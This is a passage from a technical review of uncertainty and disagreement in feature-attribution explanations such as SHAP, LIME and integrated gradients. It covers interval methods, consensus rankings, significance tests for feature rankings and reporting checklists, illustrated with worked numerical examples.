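- The *frequentist* method keeps every model whose training loss is close to the lowest achievable and reports the lowest and highest scores among them. Learning theory determines how close is close enough.
- The *Bayesian* method starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it with the data, draws models from the result and reports the middle 95% of their scores.
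- The *conformal* method simulates the whole process. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate artificial outcomes, trains a new model on them, and records how far the new model's scores are from those of the model that generated the data. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these distances becomes the margin around the scores of the real trained model.

| Method | Intervals containing the true score | Average width |
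|---|---|---|
| Range over refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The frequentist intervals are about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones because they have to hold for any true model in the class. The Bayesian and conformal intervals rely on the prior. When Marx and colleagues generated the data from models with a different average from the one the prior assumed, coverage fell to 75% for the Bayesian intervals and rose to 99% for the conformal ones. The conformal guarantee is an average over models drawn from the prior, so it does not ensure coverage for a particular dataset. Marx and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to choose a meaningful prior for the thousands or millions of weights in a neural network.

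In a model of real data on cars' fuel economy, the conformal intervals identified engine displacement, horsepower and weight as important with little uncertainty. In a model of protein data, the intervals supported hardly any conclusions about which features mattered more, perhaps because models that use different features predict equally well.

### A cheaper approximation for trees

Training a model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid this by keeping the structure of each decision tree and varying only the values at its leaves, the end points of the tree. A leaf's value is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. If 30 out of 50 do, the value is 0.6. With two more examples of unknown class, it could be from 30/52 to 32/52, or about 0.58 to 0.62.

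For a fixed tree, each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf values,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell}\, w_\ell ,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the value of leaf $\ell$ and the weights $a_{i\ell}$ do not depend on the leaf values. The user chooses a total number of extra examples, such as two. The cautious version of the method then puts them in whichever leaves, and gives them whichever classes, would move the score furthest in each direction. Because the score is a weighted sum, software can find these extremes quickly by placing one example at a time.

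For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, the sizes of the scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and from 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so they do not establish which score is larger, but both lie entirely above the interval for age. Overlap does not prove that the order could reverse, since the lowest score for glucose and the highest for body mass index may require different leaf values. Zhu and colleagues point out that the right test is an interval for the difference between the two scores. The same advice applies to background samples, because an unusual row can move two scores together.

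These intervals show how much the scores would change if a few training examples were added, so they don't come with a probability such as 95%. To test whether the intervals also reflect variation from retraining, Zhu and colleagues trained each model 100 times on resampled data and recorded the range of each score. For each explanation, they ranked the features by interval width and by this range, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees and between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests. A lower correlation is expected for single trees, because retraining often changes a tree's structure, which the method keeps fixed.

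The figures for forests are encouraging but easy to overrate. Unimportant features tend to have scores near zero in every model, so both methods will give them narrow ranges, which alone raises the correlation. A rank correlation also does not compare widths, so the intervals could be a tenth as wide as the ranges from retraining and still have a correlation of 1 with them. The intervals are useful for finding the scores most likely to change with retraining, but not for estimating how much they would change.

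Zhu and colleagues also found that random forests' less confident predictions had wider intervals, with correlations between confidence and interval width ranging from −0.46 to −0.74. Some confident predictions on Give Me Some Credit still had unstable rankings, which is compatible with this finding because narrow intervals can overlap when the scores are close together.

### Intervals for average importance

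Analysts often summarise a feature's importance across a dataset by averaging its absolute SHAP scores over many people. For a fixed model with exact scores, this is an ordinary average, so if the absolute scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 400 randomly chosen people, the standard error is 0.01. A confidence interval based on this standard error is for the feature's average importance in that model.

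Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, want an interval for importance in the world. They replace the trained model with the true regression function $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the marginal SHAP score of feature $i$ under this function, their target is

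$$\theta_p = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert \phi_i(X) \rvert^p ,$$

which is the mean absolute score for $p = 1$ and the mean squared score for $p = 2$.

Training a model and averaging its scores is not enough to give a valid interval for this target. Suppose a feature has no effect, so everyone's true score is 0. Errors in the model give half the people a score of 0.1 and the other half −0.1. These errors cancel in a plain average, but the average absolute score is 0.1. Explaining more people with the same model would narrow the interval around 0.1 and exclude the true value of 0. Whitehouse and colleagues calculate that the bias would be negligible only if the model's error shrank faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grew, which even simple statistical models cannot achieve.

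Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections to the average, one for errors in the estimated scores and one for errors in the estimated regression function. The calculation uses pairs of people, one supplying the input and the other the background values. In large samples, the corrected estimate of the mean squared score is approximately normally distributed around the true value, which gives a confidence interval. The mean absolute score needs an extra step because the corrections do not work at zero, where the absolute value function has a sharp corner. They replace the corner with a smooth curve that gets sharper as the sample grows.

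The method requires that the outcome be bounded and that mixtures of two people's features be possible in the real population. If two features are always equal, as in the earlier example with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, a mixture can be (1, 0), which never occurs. No amount of data can then show the average outcome for (1, 0), so the target has no definite value.

Mixtures must also not be too rare in the population. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each split evenly and agree for 99% of people. The combination (1, 0) then makes up 0.5% of the population but 25% of the mixtures, a ratio of 50. The method requires that such ratios not be too extreme on average. A ratio of 50 is allowed, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few unusual people. Critics of marginal scores object to the same dependence on unrealistic inputs, and here it limits what we can learn about the world from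 the data.

### Choices that the intervals leave out

Every interval described here is computed for a fixed reference population and rule for absent features. Even if the calculation used every subset and every row, and the model never changed, the 18-year-old driver's scores would depend on whether the driver was compared with all drivers or only with others of the same age. The marginal and conditional scores of a feature the model doesn't use can also differ, even when both are exact.

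To include this variation, an analyst has to repeat the calculation with each population and value function that could reasonably answer the question, and report the range of scores. This range is not a 95% interval, because value functions are not drawn at random from a known distribution. The analyst can give it a probability only by specifying how likely each choice is to be the right one.

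## Combining and reporting explanations that disagree

An analyst who repeats a calculation with several references, value functions or methods gets several explanations of one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

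### Measuring disagreement

All but one of the interviewees thought that the scores themselves were not comparable across methods, because LIME reports regression coefficients while SHAP divides up a prediction. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two explanations:

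- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain.
- *Rank agreement* counts only features in the same position in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

If one explanation ranks income, savings and age in that order, and another ranks savings, income and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is ⅓. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

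The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

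Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The COMPAS model of criminal defendants had seven features, and the comparison used the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02. Values just under 0.1 are low but still above chance.

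On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is unsurprising because the first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the input, while the second multiplies a slope by the input's distance from a reference.

### How people choose between explanations

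Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, nearly a third were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

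None of these reasons determines which comparison an explanation should use. Trusting intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find faults, as the digit network that relied on a corner pixel pattern showed.

In the study, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations at work. Of these, 12 (86%) had no principled way to resolve them: seven used arbitrary personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. This is good evidence that some practitioners lack a sound procedure, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

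### How much of the disagreement comes from the reference

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which the outcome was the sum of a known effect for each feature, plus noise. They trained neural networks on these data and, for each feature, measured the correlation between its attribution scores and its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

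This correlation doesn't change when a new reference shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. In the loan model, an applicant's income score is 2 × income − 2 × reference income. Changing the reference from an applicant with nothing to the average applicant lowers everyone's income score by 8 and everyone's savings score by 1, so each feature's old and new scores correlate perfectly across applicants. Yet for the applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 4, the top feature changes from income to savings.

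Koenen and Wright also found that, in their networks with standardised inputs, most methods that compare the input with a reference produced scores that correlated closely with the true effects, even though the methods could rank the features of a single case differently. They conclude that the disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". On the COMPAS data, most methods other than plain gradients also gave highly correlated scores for each feature but ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

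The exceptions included plain gradients, which often had correlations near zero with the true effects because they measure sensitivity to a change rather than a contribution. But when the effects were linear, plain gradients were excellent at separating the ten features that mattered from ten that did not. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked less well for nonlinear effects, which a single gradient approximates poorly. Changing the reference would not remove either difference.

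The conclusion is limited because the simulations had no correlated features or interactions. When effects are additive, changing the reference shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. In the product model $x_1 x_2$, the integrated gradients score for $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2/2$ against (0, 0) but $x_1(x_2 + 3)/2$ against (0, 3). The difference, $1.5x_1$, varies from case to case, so even the correlation between the two sets of scores can be low. The study shows that references can produce much of the observed disagreement, but it does not measure their share in models with strong interactions.

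Before concluding that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend confirming that both explain the same output with the same features, comparing their references and value functions, and measuring each method's approximation error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement, such as the one between integrated gradients and the Shapley value on the function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

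Another approach is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. This may spare users conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. It also doesn't help the user determine which reference fits the question.

### What an average hides

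The product model at (2, 3) illustrates the effect of combining explanations. Integrated gradients gives these scores for three references at which the model's output is 0.

| Explanation | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| Reference (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | $x_2$ first |
| Reference (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | $x_1$ first |
| Average of the three | 3 | 3 | Equal |
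| Consensus of the three | – | – | No claim |

Averaging the scores makes the features look equally important, although this is true for only one of the three comparisons. Averaging the ranks also produces a tie.

Averaging attributions over references has a definite meaning, as with expected gradients. Averaging the scores of several models against the same reference is also meaningful, because for methods such as SHAP it gives the scores of the averaged model. Averaging LIME coefficients with SHAP scores has no such interpretation, because they are different quantities.

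### Consensus rankings

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting only the statements on which every acceptable explanation agrees. They developed the idea for sets of models that fit the data about equally well. Feature A ranks above feature B only if its score is at least as large in absolute value for every model in the set. If two models disagree, the ranking leaves the pair unordered. The method also drops any feature whose score changes sign between models.

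In one of their examples, five neural networks learned a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles, $x_3$ matters less and $x_4$ has no effect. At a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value, four networks gave $x_2$ the larger score. The average scores were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which suggests a difference that is not in the true function. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest test error, gave $x_1$ the larger score. The consensus ranking places $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ but does not rank one above the other. It omits $x_4$ because its score was positive in some networks and negative in others.

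Checking every acceptable model takes little computation for some kinds of model, such as random forests. A random forest's SHAP score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees on census income data and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. The lowest score any such forest can give a feature is the average of the 798 lowest tree scores, so finding it only requires sorting the trees by score. For one person with a high predicted income, all these forests ranked education first and marital status second, but they disagreed on the order of age, occupation and working hours.

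Laberge and colleagues also compared two defendants, using one as the reference for the other. COMPAS had given a risk score of 6 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, and a score of 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences. The researchers trained models to imitate the COMPAS scores from seven features. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. In other models whose loss was within 2% of the lowest, race had a negative contribution, while age always made the largest positive contribution. These results cannot show how COMPAS itself used race, because COMPAS takes 137 factors into account.

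Majority voting on the order of each pair of features can produce contradictions, which cannot happen when every explanation must agree. Suppose three explanations rank features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking is consistent with all three majorities.

The method extends naturally from models to references, but the analyst needs a different way to decide which explanations are acceptable. Models that fit the data badly can be excluded by their loss, and references have no comparable measure of quality. In the loan model, explanations using the references (0, 0) and (4, 1) do not agree on how to rank income and savings, but they agree that both raised the applicant's rating. Adding the borderline applicant with an income of 5.5 and savings of 1 as a reference gives income a negative score, so the explanations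 no longer agree that both features raised the rating. A consensus over many references can therefore contain almost no information. If the applicant asks only why their rating is above average, the ranking against the average applicant answers the question and the other references are irrelevant.

### Testing a ranking against sampling error

Even with a fixed reference, two features may swap ranks because the software has drawn too few samples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the order at the top of a ranking could be due to sampling error. Their procedure compares the highest-ranked feature with all the others, then the second with all those below it, and so on. It stops at the first comparison that fails and certifies the ranks above that point. At the 5% level, the whole certified ranking is correct with probability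 at least 95%. A variant certifies which features belong in the top $k$ without certifying their order.

When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test for first place at the 5% level reduces to

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > 1.96,$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two estimated scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard errors. Take the earlier example of two features with scores of 0.10 and 0.08. With 100 background rows, each standard error is 0.03 and the ratio is 0.47, so the test certifies nothing. With 1,000 rows the ratio is 1.49, which is still too low, and with 10,000 it is 4.7.

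The same formula gives the number of samples needed. If single-row scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio reaches 1.96 at

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.3^2 + 0.3^2) \approx 1{,}730 .$$

At exactly this number, random variation would make the test fail about half the time. Adding samples until it passes would produce too many false certificates, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is to use a stricter test that stays valid however often the software repeats it. The other is to discard the samples for the two unresolved features and draw new ones.

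Experiments on five datasets checked the error rates by explaining 30 inputs from each dataset 50 times. When the tests were applied to finished SHAP explanations, the share of runs with a wrong certificate did not exceed the chosen level for any input. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed errors with known variances. KernelSHAP uses the same samples for all features, so its errors are not independent, but its share of wrong certificates also stayed within the chosen level.

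Many rankings did not qualify for a certificate. On German Credit, the test at the 5% level could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. This is consistent with the changes in SHAP rankings between repeated runs, and it suggests that the samples often do not support a full list of five features.

A certificate applies only to the reference used to compute the scores. In the product model, enough samples would certify $x_2$ as the top feature against (2, 0) and $x_1$ against (0, 3), and both certificates would be correct. An analyst with several suitable references could test the ranking against each one and report only the orderings that pass every test.

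### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Four of the items cover references, value functions and variation. The last column uses invented details to show how a report on the 18-year-old driver might meet them.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The reference input, or the distribution and the number of samples from it | 1,000 drivers drawn at random from all licence holders |
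| Value function | How the method fills in absent features | Marginal: values copied from those drivers |
| Path or sampling | The path and number of steps, or how the software chose subsets | Every subset of eight features |
| Approximation and randomness | Sample sizes, seeds, variance and signs of convergence | One seed; largest standard error 0.1 percentage points |

These details take a few lines and would show readers that the scores compare the driver with drivers in general. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. Their reference item does not require researchers to explain why the reference suits the question or to try a second one. A study could therefore satisfy it with a poorly chosen reference, although readers could at least notice the poor choice.

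A different proposal, *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), adds statistics to the usual SHAP bar chart. It ranks features by their average absolute SHAP scores, then fits a linear regression to the model's outputs using only the top features, and reports each coefficient with a standard error and a confidence interval. The table also shows how well the regression fits the model and how stable the coefficients are when the data are resampled. Three of the five rows for a model of California house prices are as follows.

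| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance, but its coefficient could be positive or negative. It may raise some predictions and lower others. A bar chart of absolute scores would not show this, so the added columns are useful.

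The standard errors, though, are for the regression coefficients, not the SHAP scores. The table gives no margin of error for the 0.194, so it cannot show whether average occupancy's second-place ranking is reliable. The intervals also don't account for using the same data to choose the regression's features. In a test with artificial outcomes, they contained the target coefficient at least 97% of the time on six datasets but only 75% on California Housing. The table also omits the background data, which the SHAP importances depend on.

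There is little evidence on whether any of this helps readers. Kim and colleagues tested the coefficients but collected no data from human subjects. Goldwasser and Hooker measured error rates, and Laberge and colleagues demonstrated their rankings on example predictions. Sarpong and Commey support their checklist with arguments and short examples of compliance. No participant in the BayesLIME user study saw an interval.

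The interviews by Krishna and colleagues suggest indirectly that people who mostly read the order and signs of the top features may get more from a ranking that leaves uncertain pairs unordered than from an extra column of standard errors. A direct test would be to give two groups the same scores, tell only one group what the baseline was, and ask both what the scores explain.
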